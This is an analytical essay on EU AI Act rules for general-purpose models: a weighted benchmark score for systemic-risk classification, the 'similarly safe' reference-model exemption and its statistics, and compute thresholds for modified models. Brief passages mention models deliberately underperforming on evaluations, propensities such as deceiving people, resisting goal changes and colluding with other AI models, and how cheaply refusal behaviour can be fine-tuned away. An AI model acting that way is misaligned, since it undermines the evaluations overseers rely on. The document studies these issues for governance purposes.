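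The analyst then standardises each score by subtracting its column's average and dividing by a measure of the column's spread. Without this step, a benchmark on which models differ a lot would dominate the result.

The analyst then runs a principal component analysis. Picture each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so this direction runs roughly from "bad at everything" to "good at everything", and Hobbhahn and colleagues read a model's position along it as its general capability. In symbols,

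$$\text{score}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i-m_i}{s_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the model's result on benchmark $i$, $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and spread of that column, and $w_i$ is the benchmark's weight in the first component. With the numbers from the table filled in, this becomes

$$\text{score}=2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro}+3.27\,\text{GPQA}+2.30\,\text{MATH}+1.98\,\text{HumanEval}-5.25$$

with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1. An average model from the table scores about zero.

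Last comes the threshold, which is simply the score of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, at 0.99, for illustration and left the real choice to the enforcement authority. Two invented models show how the formula sorts:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.37 (above) |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
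| Model B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.68 (below) |
| Perfect on everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.90 |

For Model A the sum is 1.82 + 1.64 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25, or 1.37. Model A passes although it is worse than GPT-4o on two of the four tests, because its lead in science and mathematics makes up the difference. Any weighted sum lets high scores on some tests offset low scores on others. The legislators may or may not have meant "match" to allow this.

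Applying the published formula to the GPT-4o row gives 0.98 instead of 0.99, because the formula's coefficients are rounded. A model with exactly GPT-4o's results would therefore fall just short of GPT-4o. A regulator could fix this by publishing the coefficients to more digits, but until it did, a provider could easily challenge its model's classification.

The principal component analysis gives the four benchmarks almost equal weights (0.264, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.233 when rescaled to add up to one), so a simple average should give similar results. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version with a score from 0 to 1 and suspect that it would lose very little. With the threshold set at GPT-4o's score, the same nine models in their table, including GPT-4o, reach it under the full formula and under a simple average, which an official could explain to a court in one sentence.

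### Who gets tested, and how often

Running every benchmark on every model would be wasteful, so the proposal has a three-step screen, with percentages that are only illustrative:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% is assumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining, more expensive benchmarks and computes the overall score.

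The first step clears 19 of the 33 models. If missing one cut-off is enough, the second step clears three more, including Llama 3.1 405B, and leaves 11 for the full calculation. The wording doesn't make clear whether a model must miss both cut-offs.

The screen and the overall score can give conflicting results. For example, a model that specialises in mathematics and code might score 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. Its overall score would be 2.48, fourth in the table, but the screen would exempt it at the first step, so nobody would compute that score. A lower first cut-off would reduce the problem but require more testing.

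Every six months the authority would revise the benchmarks, the testing instructions and the threshold. The new threshold should fall between the least capable model that still counts as "most advanced" and the most capable one that doesn't. This lets the threshold follow the law's changing definition, which a fixed compute figure can't do. However, someone must first decide which models are in the top group. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. With OpenAI's o1-preview, which scores 2.79, only two do. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice than GPT-4o. Although the models are ranked mathematically, the number of companies that face the duties depends on the choice of reference. That choice is political, and Hobbhahn and colleagues rightly claim no expertise in making it.

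### How stable is the ranking?

An annex to the study tests how much the ranking changes when the data change. It uses Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means there is no relation between them.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points added to scores | 0.97 |
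| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One of the four benchmarks removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two of the four removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed (average of 100 draws) | 0.99 |
| 30 of the 33 removed (average of 100 draws) | 0.81 |

The annex lists two values for noise of 10 points, 0.72 and 0.82, and does not indicate which is correct. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

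That conclusion is too generous for a rule that classifies models. The table runs from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and almost any sensible test will rank those two correctly, but a classification rule has to be reliable near the threshold. GPT-4o scored 0.99 and Mistral Large 0.94, a gap of 0.05. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark, the mildest level in the annex, typically shifts a model's overall score by about 0.13. If GPT-4o's score is the fixed threshold, Mistral Large has roughly a one-in-three chance of ending up on the wrong side of it. This would have little effect on tau, since one swapped pair among 528 changes it by less than 0.004. A more useful test would count how often models cross the threshold. Under the proposal, most benchmarks would be run three times, which would help somewhat, but there is no margin of error around the threshold.

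The underlying data are also poor, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it often ran out of tokens before answering, so it would have escaped at the first step of the screen. The researchers warn that there may be other such cases, and there seems to be at least one. Llama 2 7B, a small model that got 8% on MMLU-Pro, has a MATH-level-5 score of 73.3%, just ahead of o1-preview. This may be because the researchers filled a few gaps in the table with estimates. Since removing a few models hardly changes the ranking, these faults probably don't undermine the general approach, but they do mean that nobody should use the published coefficients for a real decision.

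The first component accounts for 69% of the variation between models and the second for another 18%, so two models with the same score can still have different strengths.

### When the benchmarks run out

The scale has a ceiling of 4.90, and differences shrink as models approach it. A model with 90% on all four benchmarks scores 3.89, and one with 95% scores 4.39. The second model makes half as many mistakes, but the gap between the two is about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

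Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want to retire saturated benchmarks. Their rule counts a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, normally 100%. The rule is stricter than it looks. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly gets 98%, and the benchmark never officially saturates, even though it has stopped separating good models from better ones. The study lets the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for such errors. (The rule also requires the regulator to know which three models are the most capable, which is what the benchmarks are there to find out.)

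Applied literally, the rule excluded none of the four benchmarks in the study's own table. The top three results on HumanEval were 97%, 95% and 94%. Even so, the study said that HumanEval had plausibly stopped distinguishing frontier models by May 2025, and it predicted that MMLU-Pro would soon do the same. It described GPQA-diamond as clearly unsaturated and MATH-level-5 as apparently unsaturated, but only as of February 2025.

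The rule is hard to apply strictly for 2026 because it needs results for the three leading models under one procedure. Developers' launch tables don't provide these, as each company chooses its own settings, and a change in settings can easily move a score by more than the rule's one-point threshold. HumanEval should be dropped, based on the study's own assessment. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that frontier models had seen some of its problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A benchmark with such flaws can stay below its ceiling forever and still be useless for classifying models. MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 can't be assumed to still qualify, and a regulator would need to rerun all three on current models before relying on them.

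Without SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench would be the only test of agents left in the proposed basket. That is a serious gap, because the Commission's AI Act Service Desk says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it. None of the four benchmarks in the worked formula measures either. Replacements are available in principle, but the proposal's other criteria narrow the choice. A benchmark should be widely accepted, cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than about three days. To keep costs down, the study suggests using 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At that size, a score of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

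Benchmarks should also be public so that providers can test their own models, though the study suggests supplementing them with hidden test sets. The study also includes some defences against deliberate underperformance.

### Adding a test for harm

Even a perfectly accurate capability score would not measure how dangerous a model is. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study by one of the same three experts, argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous, for instance by helping with nuclear attacks or cyberattacks. Claude Opus 4.8 improved sharply at browser exploits while Anthropic's general index barely reflected the change, which shows how much risk can differ from general capability.

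Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" that would classify a model by both its general capability and the harmful tendencies it displays in safety benchmarks. Because safety tests are expensive, he would apply them in two tiers. He would first run the basket of capability benchmarks on all general-purpose models, along with some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded the capability threshold, or were intended for use in a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo targeted tests for cyber offence, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

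The tiers don't quite fit the argument for them, because they could miss the kind of model that Vanschoren says a capability score overlooks. Suppose a model has modest general scores but unusual skill in biology. It shows no signs of manipulation or loss of control, and its developer offers it as an ordinary assistant. The first tier would exempt it, so it would never take the biological test. Putting one short test for each major risk in the first tier would close this gap, but it would add some work for every provider.

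It is harder to judge whether the safety benchmarks are good enough to use in law. Vanschoren considers tests for cybersecurity fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control at an early stage. One of the manipulation tests, OpenAI's MakeMePay, has an AI model try to persuade another AI model to hand over money, which is quite different from persuading a person. A survey he cites lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only narrow topics, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard. Many models fail it more than 10% of the time, so a safety trigger set at 10% could cover many models that nobody considers to be at the frontier.

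That would also raise a legal difficulty. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so a bad safety result alone wouldn't bring a weaker model into the class by the first route. The Commission would have to designate it by the second, by showing that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Safety results fit the law better when a model is already over the capability threshold. Its provider could submit them under Article 52 when arguing that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, and the Commission would then have to decide how much weight to give a good score on an immature test.

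## When may a new model rely on an older model's safety assessment?

A company that has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must complete a full risk assessment of every model in the systemic-risk class before releasing it. Companies often release several closely related models in a year, so much of this work would be repetitive. Appendix 2 of the chapter lets them skip part of the assessment when a new model compares well with an older one. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. A model might therefore qualify for a reduced assessment for biological weapons but still need a full one for cyberattacks.

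### Which models can serve as a reference

The older model must be a "safe reference model". It must have reached the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or its developer must have completed the Code's full assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report, the written account of that assessment. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is unacceptable.

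The developer needs to know the reference model well, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. Under the Code, a developer counts as knowing its own models this well. It counts as knowing anyone else's model this well only if it has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. That rules out most rivals' models, and downloadable parameters alone may not be enough.

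The weak point is the cut-off date, because a model released before July 2025 needs no assessment under the Code to count as a safe reference. The chapter's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time, so all three meet the date condition. But METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests frontier models, notes that Anthropic had, as a precaution, treated Opus 4 as if it might have reached a threshold for biological risk and had added matching safeguards. Anthropic could still use the model as its reference for biological risk, unless doubts about whether it reached that threshold count as reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

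According to the European Commission, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. Appendix 2 sets no date after which these models stop qualifying as references. But a new model must score no higher than its reference, so a model from early 2025 can only support exemptions for new models that are no more capable, which in practice means small, cheap ones.

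### What the new model has to show

The developer first works through how the new model could cause the harm in question, and must not foresee any scenario materially different from the reference model's. It then runs light-weight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk. Every score must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", though the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the developer must know of no differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and have no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

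Every score has to pass, so a lower score in mathematics can't offset a higher one in virology, as it could under the weighted sum that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for classifying models.

The light-weight benchmarks used in this comparison must meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation, though quick checks during training need not. The developer must try hard to draw out what the new model can do and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Too little effort would lower the new model's score and make it more likely to qualify.

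The comparison is between single versions of the models. A version with extra tools or fewer safeguards counts as different, so a result for one version doesn't automatically cover another. The Code also requires developers to include a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for uncertainties such as measurement error and missing information about the reference model, but it gives no figure for the margin.

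Whether a new model may rely on an older model's safety assessment depends largely on which older model the developer compares it with. On Anthropic's browser-exploit test, Claude Opus 4.8 would probably fail if compared with Opus 4.7 but pass easily if compared with Mythos Preview, provided that Mythos Preview itself qualified as safe.

### What the developer can then skip

The Code names four duties that fall away:

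| Duty | What the developer can skip | How similar the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Having qualified independent evaluators test the model | Similarly safe on the risk in question |
| External access after release (Measure 3.5) | Giving independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | Similarly safe on the risk in question |
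| Regular updates (Measure 7.6) | Sending the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months | Similarly safe on every identified risk |
| Publication (Measure 10.2) | Publishing a summary of the Model Report, and of the company's safety framework if all its models qualify | Not stated whether one risk is enough |

All four let someone outside the company see what it is doing. The AI Office still receives the original Model Report, in which the developer must justify using the shortcut and explain why no external evaluator took part, but independent evaluators and the public may see nothing.

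It is less clear how much of its own testing the company can drop. Appendix 2 mentions "reduced" parts of the assessment, but none of the Code's measures reduces internal evaluation for similarly safe models. METR's hypothetical developer interprets the clause broadly and runs lighter evaluations that only confirm the new model is within established bounds. One of the chapter's recitals supports this approach by saying that signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. A stricter reader could reply that the drafters listed the exemptions they wanted and that internal testing isn't among them.

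If the reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. That is a long time to leave a model on the market without the basis for its exemption, but the developer's other duties continue. A serious incident involving a similar model is one of the listed grounds for updating the new model's report, and the reference is by definition a similar model. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards without waiting for the six months to end.

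The chapter contains one other exemption based on comparing models. A model is exempt from the chapter's security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The clause specifies no benchmarks or margin for this comparison.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

A lenient reader of "within a negligible margin of error" would exempt any model whose lead over the reference model is smaller than the test's margin of error. A less precise test would then make the exemption easier to get. If the reference model scores 60% on a 40-question test, a new model could score 75% without the difference being statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

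On a stricter reading, the margin of error itself must be negligible, so the test has to be precise enough to rule out any increase that matters. This reading fits the rest of the chapter better, because the required safety margin has to cover measurement error, and the glossary lists statistical power (a test's chance of detecting a real difference) among the ways to show that an evaluation is valid.

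An ordinary significance test assumes that the two models are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, which a small amount of data rarely does. A non-inferiority test, familiar from drug trials, instead assumes that the new model is worse by at least a fixed amount, and the developer needs enough data to reject that assumption. This amount, called the equivalence margin, is the largest difference that will be treated as unimportant. "Worse" here means more capable of something dangerous, whereas in a drug trial it means less effective.

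An equivalence test applies the same check in both directions, so that neither model can be ahead by more than the margin. The Code requires the check in only one direction, because a less capable new model also qualifies.

Suppose a developer sets a margin of two percentage points and tests both models on 400 questions. The reference gets 240 right (60%) and the new model 244 (61%). With $p$ for the reference's score, $q$ for the new model's and $n$ for the number of questions, and assuming that the models' errors are unrelated, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is

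$$(q-p)+1.645\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{n}}=0.01+1.645\times 0.0346\approx 0.067$$

An ordinary significance test would not detect a difference between the models. But the data are compatible with the new model being as much as 6.7 points better, so it fails the two-point margin. The test is too small to show whether the new model is more dangerous. The lenient rule would grant the exemption anyway. With a test this small, it would also, more than half the time, pass a model that was truly five points better.

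The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer that found an upper bound of 6.7 points could decide that a seven-point difference was negligible.

### How many questions would be enough?

If the two models are truly equal, the number of questions each must answer to have an 80% chance of passing is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\text{margin}^2}$$

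The 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly passing a model at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of passing a model equal to the old one at 80%. For a score of 60% and a margin of two points, the comparison needs about 7,400 questions per model. If the new model is one point better, which is still inside the margin, it needs about 29,500.

Running both models on the same questions can reduce this number a great deal. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap between them. Only the questions on which they split, with exactly one model right, can move it. Two models that each score 60% with unrelated errors would split on 48% of the questions, but close relatives usually share many of their mistakes. The formula then uses the share of split questions in place of $2p(1-p)$:

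| Equivalence margin | Unrelated errors (48% split) | Same questions, 20% split | Same questions, 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 29,700 | 12,400 | 6,200 |
| 2 points | 7,400 | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 500 | 250 |

If the models in the 400-question example had split on 10% of the questions, the upper bound would have been 3.6 points instead of 6.7. That still fails, but a few times as many questions could plausibly fix it. To get this benefit, a developer must keep the exact reference version, rerun it under the same conditions as the new model and record the answer to each question. A score copied from an old model card won't do. (Repeated runs reduce the luck in each answer, but as NIST's guidance explains, they don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions.)

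Requiring a new model to pass every benchmark makes it harder for an honest developer to qualify for the exemption. If a model equal to its reference has an 80% chance of passing each of five unrelated benchmarks, its chance of passing all five is only 33%. With no margin, that chance would be about 3%, because an equal model outscores its reference roughly half the time on each benchmark. The drafters were therefore right to allow some margin, and a regulator that allowed only a tiny one would in effect abolish the exemption.

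The right margin depends on how much harm a higher score could bring, so choosing it is not a statistical question. Two percentage points might be harmless on a general science test, but if a model writes working exploits in 1.2% of attempts, two more points would make it more than two and a half times as successful. Ideally, a regulator would set the margin from the increase in harm it was willing to accept. METR cautions that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm, so for now any margin rests largely on judgement.

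### What the scores leave out

The benchmark condition applies to capabilities alone. For propensities, the developer only has to be unaware of any difference that would materially raise the risk. The Code's list of dangerous propensities includes deceiving people, ignoring the law, resisting changes to the model's goals and colluding with other AI models. These propensities matter most for loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and they can differ between models with identical capability scores.

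A developer won't know of such a difference unless it looks for one. The chapter requires developers to evaluate propensities relevant to a risk and to do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so they can't avoid looking altogether. But it doesn't require them to run the same propensity tests on both models and show that the new model's results are no worse. Adding that requirement would be an obvious improvement, although existing propensity tests are immature.

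OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sensibly treats a frontier model's score on a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompting may bring out more later. But the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the real difference. If the reference model can score at least 60% and the new model at least 59%, the new model could still be much more capable. The comparison works only if the developer tried equally hard with both models and came about equally close to their limits. That is more plausible for two sizes of the same model than for two models built in different ways.

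### Can an exempted model become the next reference?

If model B qualifies by comparison with model A, the Code doesn't clearly say whether the developer can then use B as the reference for model C.

The better reading of Appendix 2 is that a model that relied on a reference model's assessment can't itself serve as a reference. A reference released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. If a reference loses its status, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for the dependent model, which implies that the dependent model never completed it. A developer could answer that the process allows exemptions, so a model that lawfully skips external evaluation has still completed everything required of it. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly forbid using such a model as a reference.

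Small differences can add up when each new model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the first reference model scores 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each of the next ten models is truly one point better than the last. Every comparison is within a two-point margin, but the tenth new model scores 70%, and independent evaluators may have tested none of the ten. A better test wouldn't solve this, since each one-point step really is within the margin.

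Comparing every new model with the last one that had a full assessment would stop the drift. A ten-point gap between the first and last models in the chain would be clear even on 400 questions, and the two-point margin would require a new assessment by the third step at the latest. Developers would have to keep old models running, though. They would also have to do full assessments more often as capabilities rose, which was arguably the Code's purpose.

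A long list of eligible references causes a subtler kind of drift. Suppose a company has five equally capable older models and uses the one with the highest score. On a 400-question test, that score will typically be nearly three points above the model's true level by luck alone, so the standard for the new model will be too high by the same amount. Retesting the chosen reference on fresh questions would remove this bias.

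### How developers apply the clause

Signatories' published frameworks barely explain how they would run the comparison. OpenAI cites the clause once, as a reason not to update a Model Report at its six-monthly check. The Code allows this only if the model is similarly safe for each identified risk, but OpenAI's wording omits that qualification. Another of OpenAI's reasons is that the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The Code also mentions propensities and affordances (what the model's tools and setting allow it to do), and doesn't include the word "materially".

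OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators. The Code requires external evaluation unless the model is similarly safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The published document is a summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU, so the full version may be stricter. An outsider can't tell from the summary when OpenAI would use the exemption for similarly safe models or what margin it would apply.

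xAI (2026) borrows much of the chapter's terminology but doesn't mention similarly safe models. Its framework provides for a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and for possible smaller evaluations at other times, such as the release of an updated model. The effect could be much the same as using the exemption, but without a named reference, a benchmark comparison or a justification that anyone could check.

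METR's template is more detailed than either, although METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code. The template extends the search for known differences to architecture and deployment. It also has the developer keep watching for unexpected behaviour and document the evidence for every decision that a model is similarly safe.

### Is the shortcut proportionate?

A family of three models trained together shows why a company might reuse an older model's safety assessment. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, used this example in *The EU Code of Practice*. He expected the two smaller models to need very little extra work, as long as the company applied similar safeguards to them. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so testing all three separately could take a lot of scarce expert time and probably reveal little about the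 smaller two. The drafters also made proportionality one of the chapter's guiding principles.

Campos nonetheless called the clause "pretty broad ranging", and it covers more than his example, including a successor that replaces the reference model, possibly with new training methods and a different character. He argued that the Code is hard to game because each specific measure serves a general commitment to keep risk acceptable. That gives the AI Office grounds to object when a company satisfies the wording of Appendix 2 with a poor test. But the Office would first have to notice the problem without the help of an external evaluation.

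The best-known complaints from industry concern the Code as a whole. Shah (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* that Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said it would sign the safety chapter but called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Appendix 2 partly answers the objection about excessive demands, since it is one of the places where the Code requires less work. The objection about uncertainty is harder to dismiss because nobody has said how many points are negligible.

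The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which the European Commission describes as a way to apply the Code coherently. The taskforce could agree on margins for common benchmarks and decide whether an exempted model may serve as a reference. If it doesn't, the AI Office could take up both questions when it reviews the Code, which it must do at least every two years. The first review is due by the summer of 2027.

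## When has a modified model become a new one?

Companies often alter someone else's AI model before building on it. A law firm might retrain a model on contracts, and a phone maker might shrink one to fit on a handset. The company takes on a provider's duties only if the altered model legally counts as its own. It must then document the model for the authorities and for customers who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the company must also notify the Commission and keep assessing and reducing the risks.

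Who makes the change matters as much as its size. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines (European Commission, 2025) treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and including anything the original provider does to it afterward, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that the threshold for new models applies only when someone other than the original provider makes the change. A provider could therefore double the training of its own model without creating a new one, though it would have to update the documentation and, for a systemic-risk model, the risk assessment.

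The Commission chose this broad definition because developers work in many steps that are hard to separate. They distil models (train a small one to imitate a large one), quantise them (store their numbers at lower precision) and merge the weights of several models into one.

It can also be unclear who made the change. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the customer chooses the data but the provider usually keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and says that control of the weights may be an important factor.

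### A third of the original compute

The guidelines count training compute rather than measure whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under their indicative criterion, an outside company becomes the provider if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Take the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which needed about 3.6 × 10^25 operations for 15 trillion tokens. The threshold for modifying it is 1.2 × 10^25. By the same rule of thumb, with $N$ for the number of parameters, $D$ for the original training tokens and $d$ for the new ones, the share is

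$$\frac{6Nd}{6ND}=\frac{d}{D}$$

The number of parameters cancels out, so a company that retrains the whole model reaches the threshold when it uses a third as much data as the original developer did, which here is 5 trillion tokens. A law firm with 100 million tokens of contracts would have 50,000 times too little. The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike.

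The European Commission describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking and accepts that few modifications may reach it today. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The FAQ also states the one-third rule more flatly than the guidelines do, although it adds that each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

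If a company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally considers a model that produces text, speech, images or video to be general-purpose if its compute exceeds 10^23 operations.

These substitutes are usually stricter than the real threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations. A company that knows this figure can use up to 3 × 10^24 operations to modify the model, but a company that doesn't know it can use only about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly 90 times less. Developers that keep their compute figures secret therefore make it more likely that their customers will become providers.

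The duties of a company that crosses the threshold are mostly limited to what it changed, such as the new training data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

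Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), another law firm's briefing, notes that the guidelines seem to avoid expressly calling the result a "new model". It concludes that the duties should still apply to someone who significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025. The modifier would have to comply at once, while the original provider has until August 2027.

The one-third rule appears to be unchanged. The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists no later edition, though the guidelines state that the approach may change as the technology and the market do.

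### What a compute count misses

A company that uses a third of the original compute to modify a model will probably change it significantly. The rule is less reliable below that threshold, because a company can also change a model significantly with very little compute.

Pacchiardi and colleagues list the ways to alter a model and the measures that could track each one. Fine-tuning uses compute, data and money, so any of the three could measure it. They mark all three as inapplicable to quantisation and leave only its strength, for example whether each number takes up eight bits or four. Under the one-third rule, a company could quantise a model as severely as it liked and the change would still count as zero.

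Even for fine-tuning, the same amount of compute can have very different effects. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, which takes less compute than retraining the whole model. Pacchiardi and colleagues also stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. If a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is as easy to remove as other things it has learned, the modifications that matter most for safety could be among those that need the least compute.

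The AI Act has a different test for high-risk AI systems. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. This test works because a high-risk system has an assessed purpose to compare against. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the definition doesn't work for such models.

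The two tests can also give different results for the same update. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a hiring tool whose accuracy changes significantly when the vendor replaces its general-purpose model with a newer version. If the newer version comes from the same pre-training run, it is legally the same model, but the hiring tool may still have undergone a substantial modification and need a new assessment.

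CERRE supports numerical thresholds where feasible because they make the law predictable, but only if they are technologically neutral. A rule that counts training but ignores quantisation does not seem very neutral. Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series of papers.

### Measuring the change in ability

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the original and altered models and measuring how far apart they are, regardless of who made the change. Some alterations don't count, such as moving the model to different chips that produce identical output. Better prompts and added tools don't count either, because they leave the model itself unchanged. This is a sensible way to define a model, but a company could make a model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools, and the measured distance would still be zero.

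Their preferred measure starts from a capability profile, a list of estimated ability levels, one for each of four broad cognitive domains. Testers use questions labelled by how much of each ability they demand, and estimate the model's levels from its success rate at each level of difficulty. With $C_{o,i}$ for the original model's level in domain $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ for the altered model's, two possible distances are

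$$d_1=\sum_i |C_{o,i}-C_{a,i}| \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_\infty=\max_i |C_{o,i}-C_{a,i}|$$

The first, called L1, adds up the changes in all four domains. The second, L∞, is the largest single change. They can rank modifications in opposite orders. Suppose the original profile is (3.0, 3.5, 3.2, 3.8):

| Altered profile | Kind of change | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.1, 3.4, 3.3, 4.6) | One large jump | 1.1 | 0.8 |
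| (3.3, 3.8, 3.5, 4.1) | A small rise everywhere | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1, which ranks the large jump as the smaller change. Their reason is that L1 adds up neatly over several modifications. If one company raises a model's first ability by 0.3 and another then raises its second by 0.3, L1 gives 0.3 for each step and 0.6 overall. L∞ gives 0.3 for each step and still only 0.3 overall. (L1 adds up exactly only if later changes don't undo earlier ones.)

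That is a good reason if the regulator mainly worries about gradual drift. For safety, a jump of 0.8 in one ability seems more worrying than four rises of 0.3, and any L1 limit low enough to catch the jump in the table would also catch the small rises. A regulator could use both distances and treat a model as new if either exceeds its limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that L∞ is useful for making sure that no single ability has moved too far.

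L1 also treats losses and gains alike. A company that compresses a model and lowers every ability by 0.3 gets the same 1.2 as one that raises every ability by 0.3. Buyers would want to know about either change, but it would be odd to impose systemic-risk duties on a company just for making its model worse.

Measurement error increases both the L1 and L∞ distances, because absolute differences can't cancel each other out. If each estimated level has a standard error of 0.1, testing the same unchanged model twice would give an average L1 of about 0.45 and an average L∞ of about 0.21. Any threshold would have to be well above those values. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who set no threshold, acknowledge that a model with some randomness will differ from itself. They add that setting one may require data on how many altered models each possible threshold would catch.

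### Comparing the answers one by one

The second direct measure is CAPA, the score from Goel and colleagues for how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies predict. Here a regulator would use it the other way round and treat the altered model as new if its CAPA with the original fell below some value. The formula is

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

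The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all the questions. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach:

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{k-1}$$

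Here $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and $k$ is the number of options per question. If $k$ varies between questions, the evaluator averages the last fraction. The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on the same wrong one.

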